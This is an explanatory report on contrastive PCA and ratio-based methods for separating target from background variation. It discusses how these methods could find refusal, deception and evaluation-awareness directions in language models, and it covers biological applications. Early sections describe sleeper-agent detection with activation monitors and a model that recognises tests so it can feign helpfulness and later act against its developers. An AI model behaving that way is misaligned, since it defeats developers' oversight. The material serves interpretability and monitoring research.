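# Contrastive Dimensionality Reduction for Finding Refusal, Deception and Evaluation-Awareness Directions in Language Models

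## What is a safety-relevant direction, and why compare it with a background?

Contrastive dimensionality reduction is a family of statistical methods for finding what varies in one dataset but not in another. The analyst supplies a target dataset, which contains both the variation of interest and unwanted variation, and a background dataset, which contains only the unwanted variation. The method then computes a few directions along which the target data spread out but the background data do not. Researchers developed most of these methods for genomics and neuroscience, where the two datasets often come from a treated group and a control group. Since 2025, researchers have tried related methods on the internals of large language models to look for signals that go with refusing a request, deceiving someone or recognising a test.

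### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, has 28 layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space.

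In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds to the activation and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step roughly as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, the attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP term is the output of a small network that works on each token separately. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, something that layer 10 adds is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it, which makes the residual stream a convenient place to look for signals.

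A direction is a unit vector v in activation space that a researcher takes to represent a concept or behaviour. The dot product vᵀh measures how far the activation h extends along v. Researchers assume that, for some concepts, vᵀh rises when the concept is present and moving the activation along v changes what the model does. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which all the concepts a network uses are directions, from a weak one, in which only some are. There are counterexamples to the strong version, since language models represent the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a spiral. The weak version is very hard to refute because any concept that fails a test can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each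 claim limited to one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset.

Their survey illustrates why this matters with a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers tried to read the state of the board from the model's activations with a linear method. Accuracy was 62–75% when they classified the piece on a square as black or white, but reached 99% at the fourth layer when they classified it as the current player's or the opponent's. So a failed search for a "deception direction" might mean only that the model uses different categories from the researcher's.

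*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that we should expect some linearity because a network contains many linear operations, which can handle a concept with little distortion if it lies along a direction. It treats linearity as an approximation that often holds over a useful range, and this report uses the word "direction" in that sense.

### Four ways to summarise activations

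Variance measures how far a set of numbers a₁, …, aₙ spreads around its average ā:

variance = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)²

Activations are lists of numbers, so a single variance is not enough. The covariance matrix C records the variance of every coordinate and the degree to which each pair of coordinates rises and falls together. For activations x₁, …, xₙ with average x̄,

C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

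The matrix also gives the spread along any direction one cares to name: the variance of the data along a unit vector v is vᵀCv. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction where that spread is largest,

v₁ = the unit vector v that maximises vᵀCv

and then for the next largest at right angles to the first, and so on. The solutions are the eigenvectors of C, in order of their eigenvalues. PCA uses no labels. It finds whatever varies most, and this may have nothing to do with the question the researcher is asking.

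The other two tools do need labels. The difference of means takes activations from two conditions, A and B, averages each group, and subtracts:

δ = mean of h in A − mean of h in B

Scaled to length one, δ is a direction. A linear probe is a classifier that learns a weight vector w and an offset b from labelled examples so as to predict the label of a new activation,

ŷ = g(wᵀh + b)

where g turns the score into a probability. For a yes-or-no label, w scaled to length one is also a direction. An accurate probe shows that the information is there to read. It does not show that the model uses the information when it writes its answer, and Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often runs these two claims together.

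### Refusal, deception and evaluation awareness

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is the easiest of the three targets to label, because anyone can read the reply and see whether the model declined. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, usually at the last token of the instruction, and called the result the refusal direction. They warned that it might instead represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person could interpret.

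Deception is harder to define. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to bring about some outcome. Their definition excludes plain errors, hallucinations, false statements without deceptive intent, and reflexes. For example, if developers train a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice, the model has probably learned to respond to a cue, without aiming to make Alice believe anything in particular. They consider it unclear whether a model playing a deceitful character is deceiving anyone.

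Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or only internal, that the current conversation is a test and not real use. A system would need this awareness to feign helpfulness during testing and then act against its developers after release, a possibility that Smith and colleagues describe. If a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

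One use of a known direction for any of these would be monitoring, which means computing vᵀh while the model runs and raising an alarm when it passes a threshold. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally in one context (the year is 2023) and harmfully in another (the year is 2024). The detector used the difference between mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. It distinguished the two contexts with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random prompt from the harmful context scored higher than a random prompt from the normal one more than 99% of the time. The researchers explained that the two groups of activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The score therefore shows that the alarm worked on this model,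 but provides little evidence that the direction represents danger.

A second use is steering, which replaces h with h + s·v while the model runs, where s sets the strength. Steering changes the model's behaviour without retraining, and it can also test hypotheses about mechanism. If steering along v reliably changes how often the model refuses, that is evidence that something along v influences refusal. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more than this, since steering along one direction can affect several concepts at once. The reverse test, removing the component along v, can also be inconclusive, because behaviour may stay the same if the model holds the same information elsewhere.

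### What a simple contrast mixes together

All of these uses depend on v representing the intended concept. Arditi and colleagues built their contrast from harmful instructions in three collections of harmful prompts (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC 2023) and harmless instructions in Alpaca, a general collection. A typical harmful instruction is "How can I make a bomb?" and a typical harmless one is "Generate a list of five books related to machine learning." The model refuses the first and answers the second, but the two also differ in topic (weapons or books), form (a question or a command) and length (the first is about half as long).

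A little algebra shows what happens to such differences. Suppose, as the strong form of the linear hypothesis has it, that an activation is roughly a sum of concept directions φᵢ, each with a strength aᵢ. Then

δ ≈ Σ (average aᵢ in A − average aᵢ in B) φᵢ

Every concept that is stronger on one side contributes to δ in proportion to the imbalance. We can't tell from δ alone which part is refusal and which part is weapons vocabulary or sentence form, unwanted parts that researchers call nuisance variation. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap, and a direction estimated from limited data can pick up other factors that happen to occur alongside the concept.

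There is direct evidence that probes have the same weakness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to tell malicious prompts from benign ones. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections, but fell to between 0 and 43% on malicious prompts from collections the probes had not seen. A word-counting classifier with no access to the model did nearly as well as the probes on the collections used for training.

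Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts while keeping the grammar and length, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making "a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless prompts to break up the original phrasing, the classifiers correctly passed 83–100% of them. They also wrongly flagged 40–80% of a separate set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". This is strong evidence that phrasing and vocabulary influence the learned direction. The experiment does not measure the effect of length, which the rewriting held fixed, and the classifiers' task was to spot malicious prompts, not refusals. A difference of means from the same prompts could also pick up phrasing and vocabulary, by the formula above.

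One remedy is to balance the two sets by hand, or at least to check whether a nuisance such as topic could explain the directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) acknowledges that its directions could reflect the topics of the prompts, and sorts the prompts that call for refusal into 18 subject areas. The largest, violence and weapons, makes up 12%, and politics and law appears in all 11 categories of refusal, so a single topic is unlikely to explain the directions. But this check covers only topic, and other nuisances, such as phrasing and length, would each need their own.

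### Digits on grass

A background dataset offers a different remedy. The standard illustration comes from Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*. They superimposed handwritten 0s and 1s from MNIST, a widely used collection of digits, at random on photographs of grass to make a target dataset of 5,000 greyscale images, each 28 by 28 pixels. The task was to discover, without labels, that the images contain two kinds of digit.

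Ordinary PCA fails at this because the grass varies more than the digits do, so the top components mostly capture variation in the grass. When Abid and colleagues plotted the images along the first two components, the 0s and 1s were hard to tell apart. They then added a background dataset of other grass photographs, without digits. Their method, contrastive PCA, subtracts a weighted copy of the background covariance from the target covariance before finding the top directions. With this method, the images formed two clusters, one for each digit. The pixels with the largest weights were where the strokes of the 0s and 1s lie, and most other pixels had small weights.

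The background must contain the pattern of variation that the analyst wants to remove, but its images did not have to match the target images one by one. Photographs of sky gave similar results to photographs of grass, because their pixels vary together in a similar enough way.

The target and background play different roles from the two conditions in a difference of means. The target contains both the 0s and the 1s, and the background contains only grass. Abid and colleagues stress that contrastive PCA looks for structure within the target that the background lacks, rather than trying to tell the two datasets apart. For refusal, the target would be a set of prompts, some of which the model refuses and some of which it answers. The background would be a set of prompts that it always answers, with the same spread of topics, wording and length. Suppose the target has variance 9 along a topic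 direction and 1 along a refusal direction. PCA will rank the topic direction first. If the background has variance 9 along the topic direction and 0 along the refusal direction, only the refusal direction has more variance in the target than in the background.

That ideal case depends on the background. If alarming words occur only in the target, the comparison will pick up vocabulary as well as refusal. A useful background would therefore need prompts that sound dangerous but that the model answers, like the one about killing a Python process. If the background includes some refusals, the method will remove part of the signal it is meant to find.

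### Not the same as contrastive learning

Contrastive learning is a much better-known technique that has little in common with these methods except the word "contrastive". It trains a neural network, the encoder, on pairs of examples. Training pulls the encoder's outputs together for positive pairs, such as two altered copies of one photograph, and pushes them apart for negative pairs, such as two unrelated photographs. *Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020), a review of the field, dates its beginnings to the early 1990s. Hawke, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Contrastive Dimension Reduction* that newcomers confuse the two methods. They say the difference is that contrastive learning creates its pairs artificially, by altering examples, while contrastive dimensionality reduction uses a contrast that already exists between two datasets (they call the target the "foreground").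 Papers on language models also use the word more loosely. Barez and colleagues call the ordinary difference of means for refusal a "contrastive construction", although it involves no background dataset.

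## How does contrastive PCA work, and why did others replace its subtraction with a ratio?

Contrastive PCA separated the digits from the grass by subtracting a weighted copy of the background covariance. The weight is hard to choose, and most later methods are attempts to avoid choosing it.

### The calculation

Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017) set out the algorithm in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, the preprint of the paper with the images of digits on grass. The algorithm takes n target points, m background points and a non-negative contrast parameter α.

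1. Centre each dataset separately: subtract the target average from every target point and the background average from every background point.
2. Compute the two covariance matrices, A for the target and B for the background.
3. Compute A − αB and keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, usually the top two.

The first of these eigenvectors is the unit vector v that maximises

vᵀAv − α vᵀBv

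which is the target variance along v minus α times the background variance along v.

The two datasets can have different sizes, n and m. Abid and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the error in the estimated directions shrinks in proportion to √(d/min(n, m)), where d is the number of dimensions. The smaller dataset therefore limits the accuracy, and halving the error takes about four times as much data.

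Centring removes any difference between the target and background averages. If a model refused every target prompt and answered every background prompt, refusal might appear mostly as a shift in the average, and contrastive PCA would miss it. To find a refusal direction, the target data therefore has to include both refused and answered prompts.

Subtracting the background covariance exactly once (α = 1) should work best if each target point is the sum of a signal and uncorrelated nuisance variation, and the nuisance variation has the same covariance as the background. Then A = S + B, where S is the covariance of the signal, so A − B = S and the top eigenvectors of A − B are those of S. *An online algorithm for contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (Golkar, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2022) gives the same argument but reports that larger values of α often do better in practice, and that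 no theory explains why.

At α = 0, contrastive PCA ignores the background and is just ordinary PCA on the target. As α grows, the method penalizes background variance more heavily. In the limit, it projects the target onto the background's null space, the set of directions along which the background does not vary, and runs PCA there. If the background varies at least a little in every direction, there is no null space, and the method picks the direction with the least background variance, as Hawke and colleagues note. How much the target varies along that direction no longer matters.

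Each α between the extremes gives a different compromise. Abid and colleagues prove that, for every direction found this way, no other direction has both more target variance and less background variance. This rules out plainly bad directions, but many directions can meet this condition, and the theorem doesn't help choose among them.

### Choosing α by clustering

Abid and colleagues handle this by trying many values, by default 40 spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 1,000. For each value, they compute the subspace spanned by the top components. They measure how similar each pair of subspaces is by multiplying the cosines of the principal angles between them, then use these similarities to sort the subspaces into a few clusters. They plot the target data in the most typical subspace from each cluster, and the user picks one of the plots.

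Choosing α by eye can go wrong, as de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues found in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* (2025). Their target dataset was photographs of happy and angry faces, and their background was neutral faces of the same people. The automatic procedure suggested α = 0.2 and α = 1.7. At 0.2 the faces formed two distinct clusters, but these reflected skin colour, which should vary equally in the two datasets. At 1.7 the clusters correctly reflected expression but were less distinct, so a user without labels would have had good reason to choose 0.2.

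The suggested values also depend on how many components the user requests. With recordings from rat neurons, requesting two components produced several values, one of which (about 1.4) revealed a meaningful pattern. Requesting all 48 produced 0.4 and 942.7, and neither revealed anything.

*Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (Tu, Foss and Zhao, 2021) derives α from a constraint instead. They scale every feature to unit variance, then look for the unit vector with the most target variance among those with a background variance of at most 1. After this scaling, 1 is the average background variance over all directions, so the search excludes directions where the background varies more than average. The Lagrange multiplier of this constraint is α, the rate at which target variance would rise if the limit were relaxed slightly.

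Their method also accepts several backgrounds, each with its own multiplier, as in A − α₁B₁ − α₂B₂. In a test on photographs of faces, six separate backgrounds, one for each other emotion, brought out fearful expressions better than a single pooled background did. Someone studying a language model could in principle use one background for topic and another for format. The limit of 1 is still a choice, and it would exclude a concept that lies along a direction with above-average background variance.

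### Why subtraction favours high-variance directions

De Oliveira and colleagues attribute the trouble with α = 1 to errors in the estimated variances, which grow in proportion to the variance. For normally distributed data, the standard error is about √(2/n) times the variance, or 4.5% of it with 1,000 samples. That is 4.5 for a direction with variance 100 and 0.045 for a direction with variance 1. Subtracting B from A does not remove these errors, so a high-variance direction with no real difference can easily rank above a low-variance direction with a real one.

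They demonstrated this on synthetic data with 100 dimensions, ordered from the largest variance to the smallest. They doubled the size of dimensions 71 and 72 in one dataset, and of dimensions 81 and 82 in the other. The remaining dimensions had the same size in both. With 100,000 samples, A − B picked out the correct dimensions. With 1,000 samples, it failed because the sampling error in the high-variance dimensions was larger than the signal in 71 and 72.

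Raising α above 1 penalises high-variance dimensions, which counteracts the bias. In this simulation, α = 2 recovered dimensions 71 and 72, but other values gave wrong answers that looked just as plausible. De Oliveira and colleagues could tell which was right only because they had generated the data. This probably explains the pattern that Golkar and colleagues could not.

A harder version had two enriched dimensions, one with high variance (dimension 19) and one with low variance (dimension 92). α = 2.6 gave the correct solution, but 2.2 and 3.0 did not. The default list of 40 values has only one value between 2.2 and 3.0, at about 2.73.

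A smaller example makes it possible to follow the arithmetic. Suppose that activations vary along three axes at right angles, without correlation between them:

- a topic axis, with background variance 100 and estimated target variance 105
- a concept axis, with background variance 1 and estimated target variance 4
- a near-constant axis, with background variance 0.01 and estimated target variance 0.05

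We want the concept axis. The difference of 5 on the topic axis could be chance, since it is about one standard error with 1,000 samples. The near-constant axis might reflect something trivial, such as a rare punctuation mark that is slightly more common in the target.

When the axes are uncorrelated, contrastive PCA picks the one with the highest score: 105 − 100α for topic, 4 − α for the concept, or 0.05 − 0.01α for the near-constant axis. At α = 1 the scores are 5, 3 and 0.04, so it picks topic. The concept scores higher than topic when α is above 101/99, or about 1.02. The near-constant axis scores higher than the concept when α is above 3.95/0.99, or about 3.99. Contrastive PCA therefore picks the concept only when α is between about 1.02 and 3.99.

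Of the 40 default values of α, 10 give the topic axis, 6 give the concept axis and 24 give the near-constant axis. If the clustering works well, the user will see one plot for each axis and will have to guess which one shows the concept.

Looking for stable results would not settle which α to use either. *Disentangling Shared and Target-Enriched Topics via Background-Contrastive Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2026) keeps the subtraction in a method that breaks data into non-negative parts. The method increases α gradually, discards values at which the solution degenerates, and uses one from the range where results are stable. This is sensible protection against a badly chosen α, but in the three-axis example all three answers are stable over some range of α, and the near-constant axis is stable over the widest range.

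### Dividing instead of subtracting

Since sampling error is proportional to variance, it is natural to divide by the background variance. A ratio method looks for the direction v that maximises

R(v) = vᵀAv / vᵀBv

If a direction has the same true variance in both datasets, its true ratio is 1, whether that variance is 100 or 0.01. With 1,000 samples in each dataset, the estimated ratio along any one such direction has a standard error of about 6%.

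The solution takes a few lines. Multiplying v by a constant leaves R unchanged, so we can choose its length to make vᵀBv = 1 and then maximise vᵀAv. Introducing a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

Av = λBv

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which standard numerical software can solve. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ shows that λ equals the ratio, so the eigenvector with the largest λ is the best direction. Equivalently, one can rescale the space so that the background has variance 1 in every direction, run ordinary PCA on the target, and transform the result back.

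Wang, Chen and Giannakis (2017) proposed this ratio in *DPCA*, the same year as the contrastive PCA preprint. Later researchers rediscovered it under other names. In *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis I*, Carilli, Jackson and Pachter (2025) call it ρPCA, after the usual symbol for a Rayleigh quotient, and note that electroencephalography researchers have used the same mathematics since 1990.

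One advantage of the ratio is scale invariance. If every background variance doubles, every ratio halves and the ranking stays the same. In contrastive PCA, doubling B has the same effect as doubling α, so a value of α that worked for one background may fail for another that differs only in having more variance overall.

Wang, Chen and Giannakis show that contrastive PCA gives the same first direction as the ratio if α equals the largest ratio, λ*. At that setting, vᵀAv − λ*vᵀBv is at most zero for every direction v, and it equals zero for the direction with the largest ratio. Carilli and colleagues derive the subtraction as a first-order approximation to the ratio, under the strong assumption that target variance changes little near the best direction.

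This suggests setting α iteratively, as *Network Comparison with Interpretable Contrastive Network Representation Learning* (Fujiwara, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) does when comparing networks. One runs contrastive PCA, computes the ratio of target to background variance for the result, uses that ratio as the new α, and repeats. In the three-axis example, starting from α = 0 gives topic, whose ratio is 1.05. Setting α = 1.05 gives the concept, whose ratio is 4. Setting α = 4 gives the near-constant axis, whose ratio is 5, and further iterations keep selecting that axis instead of the concept.

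So the plain ratio fails on this example. Here are the scores for several methods, including a corrected ratio that adds 0.1 to each background variance:

| Axis | Subtraction, α = 1 | Subtraction, α = 2 | Subtraction, α = 5 | Plain ratio | Ratio with 0.1 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | **5** | −95 | −395 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Concept | 3 | **2** | −1 | 4 | **3.64** |
| Near-constant | 0.04 | 0.03 | **0** | **5** | 0.45 |

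Division removes the bias towards high-variance directions, but it can favour directions where the background hardly varies. Whether it improves on subtraction depends on where the signal is. De Oliveira and colleagues concede that α could help an investigator who already knows whether the pattern lies in high- or low-variance dimensions.

### The variants and the dispute about them

De Oliveira and colleagues put several versions of the ratio into one software package, generalised contrastive PCA. Version 1 is the original contrastive PCA. The main alternatives are:

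- version 2, which maximises A/B, the plain ratio
- version 3, which maximises (A − B)/B, the relative increase over the background
- version 4, which maximises (A − B)/(A + B), and treats the two datasets symmetrically

Here A and B are the variances along a given direction. The value of version 4 ranges from −1, when only the background varies, to 1, when only the target does. Swapping the datasets reverses the signs but leaves the directions unchanged. De Oliveira and colleagues recommend version 4 when the second dataset is itself of interest, as in a comparison of sleep with waking, and not just a background to remove. In their simulation, it recovered the enriched dimensions of both datasets, including in the harder case.

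As long as the background varies in every direction, these three versions rank directions identically and have the same eigenvectors. If r is the ratio A/B, then version 3 is r − 1 and version 4 is (r − 1)/(r + 1), and both rise whenever r rises. In the three-axis example, version 4 gives 0.02, 0.60 and 0.67, so it picks the near-constant axis, as the plain ratio does.

Woller, Menrath and Gharabaghi (2025) pointed out in a formal comment, *Generalized contrastive PCA is equivalent to generalized eigendecomposition*, that all of this is the established generalised eigenvalue problem. De Oliveira and Sjulson (2025) agreed in *Response to comment on "Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets"*, but the two groups disagreed about whether to call the method supervised. Woller and colleagues think it is, because the researcher labels each point as belonging to one dataset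 or the other. De Oliveira and Sjulson reply that a supervised method learns from examples of the desired output, and that this one does not try to predict which dataset a point came from. To use the method for refusal, the user has to supply two sets of prompts but does not have to label each reply.

A more substantive disagreement concerns versions 2.1, 3.1 and 4.1, which force the directions to be at right angles. An ordinary ratio method gives directions that satisfy vᵢᵀBvⱼ = 0, so the background data are uncorrelated along any two of them, but the directions need not be at right angles. To get right angles, the package alternately takes the best remaining target direction and the best remaining background direction, each time removing what it has already found. Woller and colleagues worry that noise in the directions with the lowest ratios will restrict the later target directions. De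 Oliveira and Sjulson answer that the directions with the lowest ratios are enriched in the background data, and that the uninformative ones have ratios in the middle. They recommend the right-angled versions for reducing dimensions and the others for interpreting single components.

That reply addresses the choice of order but doesn't fully answer the objection, because a badly estimated background direction would still limit where the next target direction could lie. The package finds the first target direction before imposing any constraint, so such an error can't affect it. The argument therefore matters little when searching for a single refusal direction, though it would matter if refusal occupied several directions.

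For several directions at once, Hawke and colleagues define the objective as total target variance divided by total background variance, with the directions at right angles to each other. They treat maximizing this ratio as equivalent to solving the eigenvalue problem, which is correct for one direction but generally not for more.

Carilli and colleagues are the most critical. They regard versions 2 and 3 as equivalent to ρPCA, reject the right-angled versions, and object that version 4 is not monotonic, meaning that adding target variance or removing background variance can lower a direction's score. But version 4's score, (r − 1)/(r + 1), never falls when either change is made, so the objection appears to be mistaken, at least under their definition of monotonic.

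They also argue that contrastive PCA can fail at every value of α. Their evidence is a simulation in 30 dimensions, with 1,000 points in each dataset, two directions of shared variation and one found only in the target. They report that ρPCA recovered the target-only direction and contrastive PCA did not. However, they ran contrastive PCA only at the four values the software suggested (0, 0.28, 5.99 and 129.15), and the result of Wang, Chen and Giannakis guarantees that some α gives the same first direction as ρPCA. The simulation therefore supports only the weaker claim that the automatic procedure can fail to suggest a good value.

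Jackson, Carilli and Pachter (2026) repeat another objection in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II*, which extends ρPCA to data arranged in space or time. The matrix A − αB can have negative eigenvalues, so it may not be a covariance matrix. This affects interpretation more than ranking, because the order of the eigenvalues is still meaningful. A negative eigenvalue means that α times the background variance exceeds the target variance, but this does not show enrichment in the background. De Oliveira and colleagues found that when α is above 1, the highest-variance dimensions get negative eigenvalues even if the two datasets do not differ along them.

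Tests on real data have not settled whether the subtraction or the ratio works better. On mouse protein measurements from the same public collection, Tu and colleagues found that the ratio separated two groups less well than contrastive PCA, but Carilli and colleagues found that it separated them better.

### When dimensions outnumber samples

The near-constant axis problem is hard to avoid with language models. Suppose each activation has 4,096 numbers and we collect one activation from each of 500 background prompts. After centring, the 500 points can vary along at most 499 independent directions, so the estimated background variance is zero along at least 3,597 others, only because the sample is small. B then has no inverse, and the ratio is infinite for any of these zero-variance directions that has some target variance. Taking an activation from every token would give many more points,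 but activations from the same prompt resemble one another, so they add less information than the same number from separate prompts.

Version 4 avoids infinite values because its denominator includes the target variance, but it does not solve the problem, since every direction with some target variance and no estimated background variance gets the maximum score of 1. With 500 target prompts as well, there would typically be a 499-dimensional space of such directions, all tied for first place. De Oliveira and colleagues describe their software as excluding directions along which the two datasets combined do not vary, which would leave these tied directions in.

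Having somewhat more samples than dimensions is not enough either. Suppose two datasets come from the same normal distribution, and each has twice as many samples as dimensions. The true ratio is 1 in every direction, but with many dimensions the largest estimated ratio is about 14, according to random matrix theory. This happens because the ratio method picks the direction with the largest ratio out of all directions, and in that direction the background sample happens to vary too little and the target sample too much.

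We could detect this error with fresh data, because a new pair of samples would give a ratio near 1 along the same direction. The same check would not rule out the near-constant axis in the three-axis example if the target really varies five times as much there, because that difference would be real, even though it isn't the one we were looking for.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which here keeps the denominator from becoming too small. Carilli and colleagues recommend replacing B with B + μI, where I is the identity matrix and μ is a small positive number. This adds μ to the background variance in every direction, which hardly changes a variance of 100 but can make a variance of 0.01 several times larger. With μ = 0.1, the concept again has the highest ratio in the example, at 4/1.1 = 3.64, compared with 105/100.1 = 1.05 for topic and 0.05/0.11 = 0.45 for the near-constant axis.

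Golkar and colleagues had earlier regularised the background B as (1 − β)I + βB, with β between 0 and 1. Carilli and colleagues criticise this because it changes the overall scale and compresses the eigenvalues. But for any β above zero, the expression equals β(B + μI), with μ = (1 − β)/β. Carilli and colleagues themselves show that multiplying the background by a constant does not affect the directions, so this form finds the same directions as B + μI.

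The ratio method also has a parameter, μ, but it may be easier to set than α. In the example, the method selects the concept for any μ between about 0.0025 and 2.9, a more than thousandfold range, whereas the largest workable α is only about four times the smallest. Golkar and colleagues saw a similar difference with handwritten digits superimposed on natural images. Their method separated the digits over a much wider range of its parameter than contrastive PCA did.

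The right μ depends on the units of the data. If we divide every activation in the example by 10, all the variances fall by a factor of 100. Adding 0.1 now gives ratios of 0.95, 0.36 and 0.005, and topic ranks first. Rescaling doesn't change the plain ratio, so regularisation gives up part of the scale invariance that was a reason for dividing. Anyone who reuses μ from another model or layer should first express it as a fraction of the average background variance.

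Another option is to run PCA first and keep only the largest components, which discards near-constant directions. The original contrastive PCA software does this automatically, reducing any data with more than 1,000 features to 1,000 dimensions. Carilli and colleagues found that this led to a poor result on a problem with 1,200 features. If the concept itself has low variance, the first PCA removes it, and no later choice of α or μ can recover it.

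## What did these methods find in genomics and neuroscience?

Researchers usually test contrastive methods on biological data where they already know part of the answer, such as which animals have a genetic condition. They run the method without that information, then check whether the directions it finds recover it. In a few studies, nobody knew the answer beforehand, and the evidence is more indirect.

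### Mouse proteins

The most common example comes from a learning experiment on 72 mice, of which 38 were normal and 34 had extra genetic material that makes them a model of Down syndrome. *Self-Organizing Feature Maps Identify Proteins Critical to Learning in a Mouse Model* (Higuera, Gardiner and Cios, 2015) analysed the levels of 77 proteins in the brains of these mice.

Abid and colleagues used a target dataset of shocked mice, some with Down syndrome and some without, and a background dataset of normal mice. PCA on the target data mixed the two kinds of mice. Contrastive PCA produced one group of normal mice and another mostly of mice with Down syndrome, a better separation than eight other methods gave. Abid and colleagues used the diagnosis only to check the result.

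They suggest that sex or age caused the variation that hid the groups, but Higuera and colleagues used only three-month-old males. The variation more likely came from differences between individual animals or between repeated measurements of the same animal.

The data contain 270 measurements from mice that received shock therapy and 135 from controls that did not. Higuera and colleagues took 15 measurements per mouse, so there were 18 treated mice and nine controls. Hawke and colleagues incorrectly give 270 and 135 as the numbers of mice.

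The background mice received shocks too. Tu and colleagues, who repeated the analysis, report that the target mice got a shock as soon as they entered an unfamiliar cage and then explored it, while the background mice explored for several minutes before the shock. Exploring first teaches normal mice to fear the cage. The group sizes in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mice Protein Expression* (2015) fit this account, because only the treatment with the shock first and a saline injection has nine mice of each kind.

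Hawke and colleagues think the two clusters suggest that shock therapy affects mice with and without Down syndrome differently. But the background contains only normal mice, so a difference in proteins that existed before any shock would produce the same clusters. To isolate the response to the shock, the background would need unshocked mice of both kinds.

The small number of animals is also a limitation, because differences between nine background mice can span at most eight of the 77 dimensions. Along the other 69, the background varies only because repeated measurements of the same mouse differ. A method that favours low background variance could therefore pick directions that separate individual mice, whatever their diagnosis. The clusters' match with a diagnosis the method never saw is still good evidence, but it comes from 18 animals, not 270.

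Several later papers reused the dataset to test new methods, including *Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2020) and *Efficient Image Splicing Localization via Contrastive Feature Extraction* (2019). Their results help compare methods but don't replicate the finding on new animals. Tu and colleagues found that contrastive PCA separated the two kinds of mouse at every value of α they tried, although the plots changed considerably between values.

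### Gene activity in single cells

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in each cell. The resulting datasets cover thousands of cells and thousands of genes, and the differences between cell types are often much larger than the effect of a disease.

Abid and colleagues combined bone-marrow cells taken from a leukaemia patient before and after a stem-cell transplant. For the background, they used bone-marrow cells from a healthy person, which should contain a similar variety of cell types. The two samples overlapped under PCA and separated more clearly under contrastive PCA. When they added a second patient's samples, contrastive PCA separated at least three of the four samples much better than PCA did, but the two patients' post-transplant cells overlapped.

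The sample labels show that the method found a difference between the samples, but not that the transplant caused it. Doctors took the samples at different times, so differences in handling could also have separated them. A single healthy sample would contain little of that variation, so the method could not have removed it.

De Oliveira and colleagues used beta cells, which make insulin, from people with type II diabetes as the target and beta cells from healthy people as the background. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the direction along which the averages of two groups are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. It did not separate the diabetic cells from the healthy ones. De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that average gene activity is the same in both groups, but failing to find a difference does not establish that there is none.

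A contrastive method might find something that linear discriminant analysis (LDA) does not. If the two groups were a university basketball team and the general public, LDA would find height, because the groups differ in average height. A contrastive method with the public as its target would more likely find age or education, because these vary more among the public than within the team.

They also ran sparse forms of PCA and of version 4 of generalised contrastive PCA, which set many gene weights to zero and so give a shorter list of genes. PCA tended to group the cells by the person they came from, whether that person was ill or healthy. The contrastive method divided the diabetic cells from different patients into two distinct clusters but found no such clusters among the healthy cells. De Oliveira and colleagues cautiously suggest that the clusters reflect different forms of the disease.

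No outside label confirms this. The main evidence is that the 20 genes with the largest weights include eight that earlier research had linked to diabetes, only slightly more than the six among the top 20 from PCA. Two of the eight, *TMEM176A* and *TMEM176B*, come from the same study that supplied the cells. That study showed experimentally that both genes affect how beta cells work, so their link to diabetes is sound. The link between the genes and two kinds of patient is much less certain, because the patients could also differ in age, medication or how their tissue was handled.

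Carilli and colleagues used their ratio method, ρPCA, to compare kidney cells from female and male mice. They applied it to 47,798 cell nuclei from four females, with 42,142 nuclei from four males as the background. The first direction had its highest ratio of female to male variance in cells of the proximal tubule, a part of the kidney that reabsorbs material from the filtered fluid. The second had its highest ratio in fat cells. The gene with the largest weight in the first direction, *Acsm2*, was less active on average in females, but its activity varied more from cell to cell than in males. Comparing only the averages would have missed this extra variation.

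Carilli and colleagues scaled every gene to a variance of 1 in each sex separately. Each gene's ratio of variances between the sexes is then 1, so the method can find only combinations of genes that rise and fall together more in one sex. They had to use the distributions of *Acsm2* counts to show that the gene itself varies more in females.

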